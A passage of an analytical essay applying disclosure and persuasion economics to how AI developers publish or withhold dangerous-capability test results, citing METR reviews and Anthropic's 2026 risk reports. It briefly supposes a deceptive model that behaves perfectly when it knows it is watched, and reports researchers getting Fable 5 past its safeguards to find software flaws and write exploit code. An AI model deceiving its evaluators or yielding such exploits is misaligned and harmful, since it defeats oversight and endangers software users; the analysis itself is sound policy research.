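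The theorem implies that if two rational parties have heard each other out and still disagree, they must have started from different priors. Economists have usually been reluctant to explain disagreements this way. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why they let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when standard decision theory derives both separately for each person. Overcoming Bias' *Rationality Requires Common Priors* agrees that the question of when disagreement is reasonable depends on the common prior assumption. The theorem also requires people to know what the common prior is. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* objects that an argument for a common prior may show only that rational people update from it, not that they know it. In the example, a public that didn't know the developer had started at 40%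 couldn't have worked out what the test had found.

Different priors are easier to defend for a new kind of danger than for something with a long record. People who disagree about how often a coin lands heads can toss it until they agree, but they can't run repeated trials to find the chance that an AI model helps cause a catastrophe.

### Showing the evidence to an outsider

One way to distinguish hidden evidence from a difference of opinion is to show a third party all the evidence and see whether it adopts the developer's view. Anthropic came close to doing this when it gave the nonprofit evaluator METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models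 had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from rival developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. If so, publishing it would have helped the public understand why the experts were unsure, but might not have led anyone to agree.

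The same case shows that a published opinion can be a poor summary of a private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader who took the public wording as Anthropic's full view would have thought the company more confident than it was.

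An outsider can also agree with a developer for different reasons. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

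An outsider can sometimes tell the public that hidden evidence doesn't explain the disagreement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report said so. A reader who disagrees with those conclusions therefore can't attribute the disagreement to unmentioned redactions. However, the assurance covers only what the assessor saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had no redactions to report, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, so they could not have ruled out that Anthropic had left evidence out of it.

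### Beliefs that suit the believer

A developer may also be less worried because believing that its models are safe is more comfortable or more profitable. It holds this belief sincerely and needn't have any secret evidence. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) reviews research on such motivated beliefs, which people hold partly because they value them. People trade accuracy against desirability, usually without realising it, so these beliefs can survive a lot of contrary evidence.

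One sign of motivated belief is that people respond more to good news than to bad. In two experiments that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people learned how they ranked on an IQ test against randomly chosen others. They adjusted their beliefs almost correctly after good news and too little after bad news. In another study, students learned the true average earnings of graduates. Those who had guessed $1,000 too low raised their own expected earnings by $347, while those who had guessed $1,000 too high lowered theirs by $159.

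This asymmetry would change what a sincere developer publishes. Suppose the less worried developer in the example, which starts at 8, gives alarming scores half the weight they deserve. After a score of 18, its estimate rises to 10.5 instead of 13, while the public's would rise to 14 if it saw the result. The developer thinks the public would overreact by 3.5, so it withholds the score. The same is true of higher scores, because the public's estimate rises faster than the developer's, so this developer never reaches the point at which a result is alarming enough to publish. It hides every score above 12.5, just as a developer that only wants less pressure would, but it believes it is keeping people from making a mistake.

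Intelligence doesn't protect people from self-serving reasoning. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which the most numerate and reflective people were better than others at interpreting neutral evidence but more prone to self-serving interpretations on charged subjects such as climate change and gun control. The temptation also grows with what people stand to lose if the news is bad, especially if they can't easily sell their stake. This fairly describes an engineer who has spent years on a model and holds shares in the company.

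Whole organisations can share a motivated belief. After the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents, investigators found that people at NASA had seen evidence that the design wasn't working and had come to treat that evidence as normal and acceptable. A developer that changes a danger threshold as its models approach it could be making the same mistake, or it could have learned that the original threshold was badly chosen. Bénabou and Tirole argue that denial spreads most easily when members of a group suffer from one another's mistakes and can't easily leave, and when disaster is rare but severe. For AI developers, the possible disaster is rare and severe, but their researchers can easily find other jobs, which should make it harder for denial to take hold.

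Critics can have motivated beliefs too. A campaigner whose career depends on the claim that AI is dangerous has reasons to discount a reassuring result, and a public that listens mostly to campaigners may adopt the same bias.

In a 1995 experiment, Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident and asked them to predict the judge's ruling. People who knew which side they would represent before reading the file made very different predictions, even though accurate predictions earned them money. Those who learned their side only after reading disagreed far less. This suggests that an AI developer could detect similar bias by having people write down what an evaluation result implies before they know whether it came from their own company's model or a rival's.

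## When the developer wants less pressure and judges the danger differently

If a developer only wants less pressure, its own opinion of the danger doesn't affect whether it wants to publish a score it already has. Before it has the score, it has to guess the result, and a developer that thinks its model is safe expects a better score than the public does. Its opinion therefore affects which publication policy it would like to promise in advance.

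### What each side expects the evidence to do

Nobody can sensibly expect evidence to shift their own opinion in a particular direction. Someone who puts the danger at 60% and expects a test to lower that to 50% on average should lower their estimate now. But *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proved that when two people openly disagree, each expects evidence, on average, to bring the other's view closer to their own, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

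Suppose the public puts the chance that a new model is dangerous at 0.6 and the developer puts it at 0.2. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. A flag would raise the public's probability to 0.86, and a clear result would lower it to 0.27. The public expects a flag 56% of the time, so it expects its probability to stay at 0.6 on average. The developer expects a flag only 32% of the time, so it expects the public's probability to fall to 0.46 on average.

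| How often the test is right | Where the developer expects the public to end up, on average | Where the public expects the developer to end up, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 95% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Always | 0.20 | 0.60 |

So both sides can welcome the same test, because each expects the other to move toward its own view. Kartik and colleagues show that both should also expect to disagree less afterwards, although a single result can widen the gap. For example, when the public started at 40% and the developer at 10%, a flag raised their estimates to 73% and 31%.

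*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents the theorem as a result about second-order beliefs, or beliefs about someone else's beliefs. The theorem requires two conditions. First, higher results must always point towards greater danger, as in Milgrom's definition of bad news. Second, for any two levels of danger, the more worried side's prior must give the higher level better odds against the lower one than the other side's prior does. Both conditions hold automatically if a model can only be safe or dangerous.

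The bell curves of the previous section illustrate the theorem. The public expected a danger of 10, while the developer expected 8 and also expects the test score to average 8. If the public gives the score half the weight in its new estimate, the developer expects publication to lower that estimate to 9 on average. With 80% of the weight on the score, the developer expects it to fall to 8.4.

### Who would promise to publish

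If pressure equals the public's probability of danger, the developer that puts the danger at 0.2 expects average pressure of 0.6 if the public learns nothing and 0.2 if it learns the truth, so it would commit to full publication. A more worried developer, which puts the danger at 0.8 when the public puts it at 0.3, expects the truth to raise average pressure from 0.3 to 0.8, so it would rather commit to silence.

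A company that sincerely thinks a danger is smaller than the public believes expects the evidence to prove it right, so it has more reason than anyone to want that evidence published. The motive for silence is stronger when a company is privately more alarmed than the public. Yet people tend to suspect a company of secrecy when it plays down a danger that worries everyone else.

A promise matters when people are unsure whether the developer has a result. If everyone knows it has one, the promise makes little difference, because unravelling would bring the result out anyway. The next table assumes that the developer has a 90% chance of having a result, that the test is always right, and that the public knows which policy the developer follows.

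| Policy | Pressure a less worried developer expects (it says 0.2, the public 0.6) | Pressure a more worried developer expects (it says 0.8, the public 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Decide after seeing the result | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Always publish | 0.24 | 0.75 |

If the developer and the public agreed about the danger, all three policies would bring the same average pressure. When they disagree, a developer less worried than the public does best by promising to publish everything, though it gains only a little over making no promise. A developer more worried than the public would do best by promising to publish nothing, and the choice of policy matters much more to it.

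The less worried developer runs into difficulty later, if the public believes its promise and the test then shows that the model is dangerous. Publishing the result brings pressure of 1, while silence brings only 0.6 because the public concludes that the developer has no result. Without the promise, the public would have been suspicious, and silence would have brought 0.94. The promise therefore raises the gain from hiding bad news from 0.06 to 0.4. The developer may have been sincere when it promised, but it can gain more by breaking its word if people trusted it more.

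Arieli and Stewart, whose developers make no binding promises, find that a developer's best rule can be sustained only if silence brings the worst reaction possible under that rule. A trusted promise to publish has the opposite effect, because it makes silence look innocent. The condition is easier to meet when pressure is all or nothing. Suppose the public reacts fully to any probability of danger above 0.5, and silence leads it to infer a probability of 0.94. Silence is then as bad for the developer as a published failure, so the developer has no reason to hide the failure, even though some silent developers really have no result.

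The more worried developer would be tempted to break its promise of silence if its model turned out to be safe, because publishing that result would cut the pressure from 0.3 to 0. A public that expected this would treat silence as a bad sign and put the danger at 0.81, so the developer would lose most of what it had hoped to gain. To keep its promise believable, it would have to withhold results that would help it.

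A company's promise to publish is therefore some evidence that it expects good results, but it doesn't reliably predict what the company will do with bad ones. The promise is even weaker evidence if companies face pressure over secrecy. In the example, even the more worried developer would promise full publication if refusing brought more than 0.45 of extra pressure.

These calculations also treat the developer's view as only an opinion. If that view were based on earlier tests the public hadn't seen, people could reasonably take a refusal to promise publication as a sign that those tests had gone badly. The more worried developer would then gain less from silence, or nothing.

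### What disagreement does to risk labels

In the earlier example, the public put the probability that the model was dangerous at 0.7 and applied pressure only when that probability was above 0.5. A developer that shared the public's estimate would expect a 70% chance of pressure under full publication. A test that passed every safe model and three in seven dangerous ones would cut that chance to 40%.

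If the developer puts the danger at 0.2, the same rule is still best, because a pass must leave the public's probability at or below 0.5, and that depends on the public's prior, not the developer's. But the developer now expects to issue a "fail" only 11% of the time (four-sevenths of 20%), against 20% with full publication. Vagueness reduces the pressure it expects by 0.09 instead of 0.3, so even slight pressure over secrecy could lead it to publish everything. For a developer at 0.9, the reduction would be 0.39, so the same rule helps a developer more the more worried it is.

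*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives a general way to make such calculations. It treats the developer as if it shared the public's prior but cared more about pressure in some situations than in others. The weight on each situation is the developer's probability divided by the public's. A developer that puts the probability of danger at 0.2 is therefore equivalent to one that puts it at 0.7 but counts pressure on a dangerous model at two-sevenths of its real size and pressure on a safe model at eight-thirds. Since the pass label leads to pressure only on dangerous models, the expected pressure is two-sevenths of 0.4, or 0.11.

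When pressure is more gradual, disagreement can change which policy the developer chooses as well as the value of that policy. The next table uses the four pressure curves from earlier, with the public still at 0.7. It shows which of three policies (publishing nothing, using the pass label or publishing everything) brings the lowest expected pressure, and what that pressure is.

| How pressure depends on the public's probability of danger | Developer agrees (0.7) | Less worried developer (0.2) | More worried developer (0.9) |
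|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | All equal, 0.70 | Everything, 0.20 | Nothing, 0.70 |
| Slowly at first, then faster | Nothing, 0.49 | Everything, 0.20 | Nothing, 0.49 |
| Quickly at first, then levelling off | Everything, 0.70 | Everything, 0.20 | Nothing, 0.84 |
| All at once, above 0.5 | Label, 0.40 | Label, 0.11 | Label, 0.51 |

In the first three rows, the developer's opinion matters more than the shape of the curve. All three developers choose the same label only when a single threshold decides the outcome. A regulator that can block a release could therefore expect optimists and pessimists to be similarly vague, whereas general unpopularity should affect them differently.

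A developer that is more optimistic than the public may still prefer publishing tiers to publishing exact scores. This follows from *Conveying Value Via Categories* (Onuchic and Ray, 2021), which studies a sender that chooses ordered categories in advance, such as credit ratings or school grades, when pressure or price is proportional to what the audience expects. To adapt one of its examples, suppose the public thinks every danger score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while the developer is sure that its score will fall between 0.2 and 0.3. If the developer publishes the score, it expects pressure of 0.25. If it publishes only the label "below 0.3", the public expects a score of 0.15, because the label also covers the scores below 0.2 that the developer has ruled out.

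Onuchic and Ray prove that full publication is best only under the strict ordering of priors that Kartik and colleagues also use. This developer's prior violates that ordering because it considers a score of 0.25 more likely, relative to 0.05, than the public does. A less worried developer that is confident about what its model will score would therefore prefer a tier boundary just above the expected score. It might defend the boundary sincerely, but readers have good reason to ask why it chose 0.3.

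### A partial test for a worried developer

When pressure is proportional to the danger the public expects, ordered tiers don't help a developer that is more worried than the public. Onuchic and Ray show that if such a developer must use ordered tiers, it does best to put every result in one tier, which amounts to silence. Alonso and Câmara found that it can usually do better with categories that don't have to be ordered, if models can have three or more degrees of safety.

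The original example concerns a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy, but the numbers also apply to an AI developer. Suppose a model's safety is 1 (dangerous), 1.5 (middling) or 2 (safe), and the developer wants the public's expectation of this figure to be as high as possible.

| Degree of safety | Developer's probability | Public's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
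| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The developer expects a safety of 1.1 and the public expects 1.7. If a test revealed the truth, the developer would expect the public's estimate to fall to 1.1 on average. Even a label that only separated safe models from all others would lower it to 1.43.

But suppose the developer runs a test that reveals only whether the model is middling. If it is, the public's estimate falls to 1.5. If it isn't, the estimate rises to 1.83, because the public thinks a safe model is five times as likely as a dangerous one. The developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model isn't middling, so it expects the public's estimate to average 1.8, which is better for the developer than staying silent.

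The public reasons correctly. It knows how the test works and expects its estimate to stay at 1.7 on average. The two sides disagree about how often "not middling" will come up. The developer expects that result because it thinks the model is dangerous, while the public is pleased to see it because it thinks the model is probably safe.

An ordinary test might in effect be a test for middling safety, though no developer would advertise it as one. For example, a test might count how often a model misbehaves when it can tell that people are watching. A moderately safe model might misbehave occasionally, while a very safe model and a skilled deceiver would both behave perfectly. A developer that privately feared it had built a deceiver would expect a perfect result and expect it to reassure the public.

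Alonso and Câmara prove that some partial test helps the sender for almost every pair of priors if there are at least three possibilities, the audience reacts to an average, and the sender's payoff changes smoothly with the reaction. This is true even if the sender and the audience want exactly opposite things. If the sender cares only about the audience's reaction, and no test could have helped it under a shared prior, the best test follows the pattern in the example, where the better a result is for the sender, the higher the probability the sender gives it relative to the audience's.

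In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a tobacco lobbyist who shares a politician's prior beliefs should commission either a fully revealing study or none at all. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. This may be because the lobbyist and the politician start from different beliefs, in which case a partly revealing study can be the lobbyist's best choice, even though the politician knows who paid for it.

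Alonso and Câmara also describe American police trials of body-worn cameras, in which every officer could watch the recording before writing a report. Critics thought this would influence the reports. According to Alonso and Câmara, the designers could have measured the influence at no extra expense by having some officers write their reports before watching, but chose not to.

Such tests would be hard for a developer to exploit in practice, because it would need to know the public's opinion in some detail, and a test that reassured some people could alarm others. For example, a group that gives the three degrees of safety probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 starts with an estimate of 1.3. A result of "not middling" lowers this to 1.17, because the group takes it as a sign of danger. If half the public thought this way, the developer's expected gain with one half would exactly cancel its expected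 loss with the other. Alonso and Câmara find that a test can still work when the sender is unsure of the audience's prior, as long as the possible priors aren't too far apart. Americans' opinions on AI probably differ too much for this, so a single regulator or a small group of investors would be a likelier target than the general public.

The argument also depends on everyone agreeing about which results each kind of model is likely to produce. If people disagreed about whether a deceptive model would pass a behaviour test, the calculation would no longer apply.

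### Whether people expect evidence to win others over

In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) tested whether people have the expectations the theorem describes. In 2024 they recruited about 600 Americans online and showed them 12 factual statements, such as that rhino horn is made of keratin or that foreign aid took more than 10% of the 2023 federal budget. Participants said how likely each statement was to be true, received a hint that they knew to be right either 65% or 90% of the time, and then answered again.

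In the main test, 202 of the participants saw what a group of earlier participants had thought of a statement and how accurate that group's hints were, but not the hints themselves. They predicted the group's average answer after the hints and could win $10 for a good prediction.

When participants already agreed with the group, they expected the hints to make little difference on average, as the theory predicts. When they disagreed, they expected the hints to bring the group closer to their own opinion, by an average of 12 percentage points with the less accurate hints and 17 with the more accurate ones. A perfect reasoner would have expected accuracy to matter much more. For example, someone whose own estimate was 20%, predicting the answers of people whose estimate was 60%, should have expected those answers to move by 3.5 points with the less accurate hints and 25 with the more accurate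 ones.

Participants gave accuracy more credit when the two opinions were more than 40 points apart. On three politically sensitive statements, they gave accuracy no credit and expected a shift of about 10 points from either kind of hint.

Agranov and Detkova found that participants changed their own answers less than the evidence justified, but traced most of the problem to participants expecting others to change even less than those others actually did. Participants also seemed to weigh the group's opinion about as heavily as their own when they guessed which hints the group would receive.

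If developers think the same way, their preferences about publication should be in the predicted direction but weaker. A developer that put the danger at 0.2 and gave the public's 0.6 equal weight would expect full publication to bring the public to 0.4, not 0.2. It would still want to publish but would have less reason to pay for a better test, particularly if it saw AI as a political subject on which nobody listens. Agranov and Detkova likewise suggest that people may not bother to share evidence if they doubt it will change others' minds.

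This pessimism may be excessive. When a hint contradicted participants who had said they were completely certain of an answer, half of them lowered their confidence to 80% or less, though in theory evidence should not change the mind of someone who is certain. Still, the participants were individuals answering trivia questions for small sums. A company that can learn from polling data and past releases could well predict the public's reaction better than the participants predicted one another's.

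### Developers that don't want to seem out of step

Some developers may care more about appearing to agree with the public about a model's danger than about how dangerous the public thinks the model is. For example, a regulator might let a company make its own safety decisions only if the company seems to share the regulator's judgement. Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026), in *Disliking to disagree*, give a similar example, in which a chief executive tries to look as if she agrees with the board so that it will leave investment decisions to her.

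In the model, the sender wants the receiver to perceive as little disagreement as possible, and the receiver can't be sure the sender has any evidence. If the sender stays silent, the receiver estimates how much the two would disagree if both had seen whatever the sender has seen.

In the yes-or-no test, with the public at 40% and the developer at 10%, the gap between them is 30 points. A clear result would narrow it to 12 points and a flag would widen it to 42, so the developer publishes a clear result and hides a flag. A developer that only wanted less pressure would do the same. But a developer more worried than the public does the reverse. If the public is at 60% and the developer at 90%, a flag narrows the gap from 30 points to 12 and a clear result widens it to 42. The developer then publishes the alarming result and hides the reassuring one, which a developer that only wanted less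 pressure would never do.

An earlier version of the paper, by Hoffmann, Khalmetski and Le Quement (2019), finds that developers whose opinions differ greatly from the public's can be the most open. If the public puts the chance of danger at 80% and the developer puts it at 20%, either test result narrows the gap from 60 points to 44, so the developer publishes whatever it finds. When the two start closer together but one is more certain, the developer tends to publish only evidence that supports the more certain side's view.

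With a full range of scores, Khalmetski and colleagues find that the sender publishes those inside an interval and hides the extremes on both sides. Suppose the public expects a danger of 10 and the developer 8, as before, but the developer is more certain, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2. A score of 18 would raise the public's estimate to 14 and the developer's only to 10, leaving them further apart than when they started. If there is a 90% chance that the developer has a result, it hides every score above about 13. (It would also hide scores below about −4, but these almost never occur.)

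In the previous section, a developer that wanted the public to react correctly, and was no more certain than the public, published a score of 18 because the score alarmed it too. A developer worried about appearances hides the same score because publishing it would show how little the evidence had changed its mind. So if a company had been open about milder results for years and an extremely alarming one then leaked, the leak would count against the explanation that the company only wanted to prevent an overreaction.

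This developer, too, would make a promise that it could later want to break. Khalmetski and colleagues show that a sender that is more certain than its audience prefers committing to publish everything over keeping its options open, while a less certain sender prefers committing to publish nothing. In the example, the developer expects an average perceived gap of 1.14 if it can credibly promise full publication and 1.19 if it can't. It thinks scores above 13 are very unlikely, so it would gladly give up the right to hide them beforehand, but it would want to hide such a score if it got one.

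## Rivals and regulators who read the same report

In the models so far, a developer had only one audience. But rivals and regulators also read what it publishes, and it may want to withhold a result from them that it would gladly show its customers.

### A score that customers like and a regulator fears

Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent*, added a second reader to the unravelling argument. In his model, a firm wants investors to think it is valuable, but an opponent, such as a competitor, will harm the firm if it thinks the firm's value exceeds some threshold. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, restates the model with an example in which values are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

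To apply it to AI, suppose a hacking test gives scores from 0 to 1, and customers pay a developer more when they expect a higher score. A regulator restricts any model it expects to score 0.7 or more, which costs the developer 0.5. Everyone knows that the developer has a score, and publishing it is free. In one possible outcome, developers withhold scores below 0.4 and scores from 0.7 to 0.9. The withheld scores average 0.4, so the regulator does not restrict developers that withhold their scores.

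| Score | Developer's payoff if it publishes | Payoff if it stays silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Withhold |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Publish |
| 0.8 | 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5) | 0.4 | Withhold |
| 0.95 | 0.45 (0.95 minus 0.5) | 0.4 | Publish |

A developer with a score of 0.8 can avoid restriction by staying silent only because developers with weak models stay silent too. If the weak ones published, the regulator would expect silent developers to score 0.8 and would restrict them all. The developer with a score of 0.95 publishes because it gains more from its customers' enthusiasm than it loses from the restriction. This may be another reason OpenAI published Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

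The same numbers allow two other outcomes. In one, developers withhold only scores below 0.3 and scores from 0.7 to 0.8. In the other, they publish everything because people take silence to mean a score of zero. Full publication is always possible in Wagenhofer's model, but partial secrecy is possible only for some combinations of threshold and cost. If restriction cost 0.4 instead of 0.5, full publication would be the only outcome.

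Suijs added a fixed cost of publishing, which rules out full publication and allows some odder patterns. If publishing costs 0.1 and restriction costs 0.95, one possible outcome is that developers withhold only scores from 0.7 to 0.9. The regulator knows this and restricts every silent developer, so even a developer with a score of zero accepts the cost of publishing to prove that its model is too weak to restrict. The silent developers would be restricted either way, so they are only saving the cost of publishing, even though they appear to be hiding from the regulator.

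### A warning that speeds up a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI companies. A developer that finds a dangerous capability through testing can warn the people who defend against it, such as those who patch software. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced models, so a rival that sees the warning may infer that it is falling behind and speed up its own research.

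Only developers with verifiable evidence of danger can issue a warning. Some of them are "advanced", meaning they have reached a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up. The rival sees the warning but not whether the developer is advanced. The table lists the model's main variables and their values in an example.

| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of developers with a dangerous finding that are advanced | 0.6 |
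| *u* | Probability that the sender is advanced, above which the rival gains by speeding up | 0.4 |
| *b* | What the developer gains from warning, including better defences and any outside reward | 1.4 |
| *K_H* | What an advanced developer loses if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| *K_L* | What any other developer loses if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| *C* | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning, such as checking and redacting it; each developer's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *C* | 4 |

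If the rival ignored warnings, every developer whose preparation cost was below 1.4 would issue one. Advanced developers would issue 60% of those warnings, above the rival's 40% threshold, so the rival would do better to speed up. But if the rival always sped up, an advanced developer that warned would gain 1.4 and lose 2, so none would warn. Warnings would then come only from the other developers, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

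The only stable outcome is in between. Ding shows that the rival speeds up after a fraction *b*/*b*† of warnings, where

*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K_H* − *K_L*)/(*q* − *u*).

Here *b*† is 2 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/0.2, or 2.8, so the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced developer therefore expects to lose 1 by warning, and warns only if its preparation cost is below 0.4, which happens 10% of the time. A less advanced developer expects to lose 0.5, so it warns if its cost is below 0.9, which happens 22.5% of the time. If both had the same evidence and a preparation cost of 0.6, only the less advanced developer would warn.

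Of 1,000 developers with dangerous findings, 60 of the 600 advanced ones and 90 of the 400 others issue warnings. Advanced developers therefore issue 40% of the warnings, exactly the share at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its plans. The other 850 developers hide their findings, even though no developer is trying to avoid public criticism. If a law forced all 1,000 to publish, advanced developers would issue 60% of the warnings and the rival would speed up every time.

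### Rewards for warning and private channels

A government might encourage warnings by paying for them or offering legal protection. If this raises *b* by a fifth, from 1.4 to 1.68, more developers of both kinds issue warnings, but the rival becomes more likely to speed up after each one. If it didn't, advanced developers would make up a larger share of those warning, and the rival would want to speed up every time.

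Alternatively, developers could have the option to report confidentially to defenders, without the rival's knowledge. Suppose a confidential report is worth 1.2 to the developer instead of 1.4, because it reaches fewer defenders. The next table compares the three arrangements for the same 1,000 developers.

| | Public warnings only | Larger reward for warnings | Confidential channel as well |
|---|---|---|---|
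| Public warnings from advanced developers | 60 | 72 | 87 |
| Public warnings from others | 90 | 108 | 130 |
| Confidential reports | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Number of times the rival speeds up | 75 | 108 | 22 |

The confidential channel works much better in this example, doubling the total number of reports and preventing most of the racing. All the confidential reports come from advanced developers, which have the most to lose from competition. Advanced developers still issue 40% of the public warnings in all three columns, because more of them are willing to go public as the rival reacts less often, until their share is back at the rival's threshold. Someone who judged the three arrangements only by who issues public warnings would therefore see no difference between them.

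Racing can cause accidents. In Ding's own numerical example, the defences that follow a warning reduce the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. With these figures, the rival in the first column speeds up half the time, so each warning reduces the risk by 1 point on average. In the second column, the average reduction is 0.6 points. The larger reward produces 30 more warnings but a smaller total reduction in risk.

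Without an outside reward, warnings can't do more harm than good, because Ding's developer would suffer from an accident too. If preventing an accident is its only reason to warn, it won't issue warnings that it expects to raise the overall risk. An outside reward can lead it to issue them anyway. A moderate reward can still be useful when the developer would bear little of the harm from an accident and so has too little reason to warn.

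The developer's own judgement of the danger therefore also affects whether it publishes, unlike in the models where it cares only about public pressure. The worse a developer thinks an accident would be, the more it cares about preventing one. If the rival speeds up after half of warnings, a warning reduces the risk on average, so a more worried developer has more reason to warn than a less worried one in the same position. If the rival sped up after more than three-quarters of warnings, a warning would raise the risk on average, and a more worried developer would have more reason to stay silent.

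### How closely the model fits AI companies

The warning Ding considers proves that a danger exists and reveals nothing else about the developer's progress. Real system cards include pages of capability scores, so rivals have little left to infer. Ding acknowledges that Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Mythos Preview model came with benchmark results, and that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. The evidence that developers react to rivals' progress in general is better. For example, OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

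The model also assumes that the rival would keep to its plans if it heard nothing. This is doubtful for companies that are already racing as fast as their computing power allows, because a warning can't speed them up much. It assumes, too, that the rival can still catch up. If the sender's lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced developers would have more reason to publish. Ding also assumes that proof of a danger makes the rival more cautious about speeding up, other things equal. A rival that thought the danger was exaggerated would learn from the warning only that it was behind.

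The exact 40% share depends on there being one rival with one known threshold. Ding finds that if rivals have different costs of speeding up, a larger reward raises the advanced share somewhat, though by less than if rivals didn't adjust. The more general prediction, that larger rewards bring both more warnings and more racing, doesn't require a single rival with a known threshold.

### Publishing just enough to avoid a disclosure rule

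A regulator can also threaten to make disclosure compulsory. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms, such as mutual funds, that compete for an investor's money. The investor would invest even without further information, and a bad report might drive the investor away, so the firms prefer to reveal little. The firms choose how informative their reports will be before they know what the reports will contain. A regulator then decides whether to impose a stricter standard, which would help the investor but be costly to run.

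A simpler example shows how the threat works. Suppose that full disclosure by each of two firms is worth 10 to the public and that imposing a rule costs 12. If neither firm discloses anything, the rule would add 20, so the regulator imposes it. If the firms together voluntarily disclose information worth 8, the rule would add only 12, no more than it costs, and the regulator leaves them alone. If imposing the rule cost only 5, the firms would have to disclose information worth 15 to avoid it.

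Suijs and Wielhouwer find that firms mostly disclose just enough to avoid regulation, but the regulator cares about total disclosure, so one firm can disclose enough for both. When regulation is expensive, two similar firms can avoid it by disclosing equal amounts. When it is cheaper, they can avoid it only if one discloses more than the other, and the firm that discloses less benefits from the other's disclosure. Each may wait for the other to disclose first, in which case the regulator steps in.

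For less risky investments, though, the more open firm may disclose everything, which is more than it needs to. Investors then do better under the threat of a rule than under the rule itself, because nobody has to pay for regulation.

Actual threats of regulation have had mixed results. Suijs and Wielhouwer report that American firms improved their disclosure of environmental liabilities in the early 1990s under threat from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not by enough to prevent further rules in 1996. Hedge funds were publicly warned in 2007 to regulate themselves, and the United States and Europe still passed new laws to regulate them. Reporting on social responsibility, however, was still mostly voluntary when Suijs and Wielhouwer wrote.

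Here the regulator threatens firms because it thinks they disclose too little. An AI developer could respond to a similar threat by publishing longer system cards, and an alarming result would help satisfy the regulator as much as a reassuring one. Under this model, developers therefore have a reason to publish bad results, but also a reason to stop once they have published enough to satisfy the regulator. Generous voluntary disclosure doesn't prove that rules are unnecessary, because it might end if the threat went away.

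Pressure over danger is different because a regulator decides whether to restrict a model based on what the evidence shows, so a developer can't satisfy the regulator just by publishing a certain amount of it. Publishing more alarming results may lead the regulator to restrict a model it would otherwise have left alone.

A silent company can free-ride on a rival's openness when that openness prevents a disclosure rule, but the rival's openness can also hurt the silent company. If the published results are frightening, officials may conclude that similar models are dangerous and may restrict those too. Companies that worry about this might press a candid rival to publish less.

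### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government restricted models from two leading developers in June 2026. To attribute either restriction to the publication of alarming results, we would need reason to think the government would have acted differently if the developer had published less.

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was open only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had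 no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to general use the next day.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed the events for Fortune from interviews with more than half a dozen people. According to their sources, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, and he did that day, 11 June. The next day, the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department's letter followed that evening.

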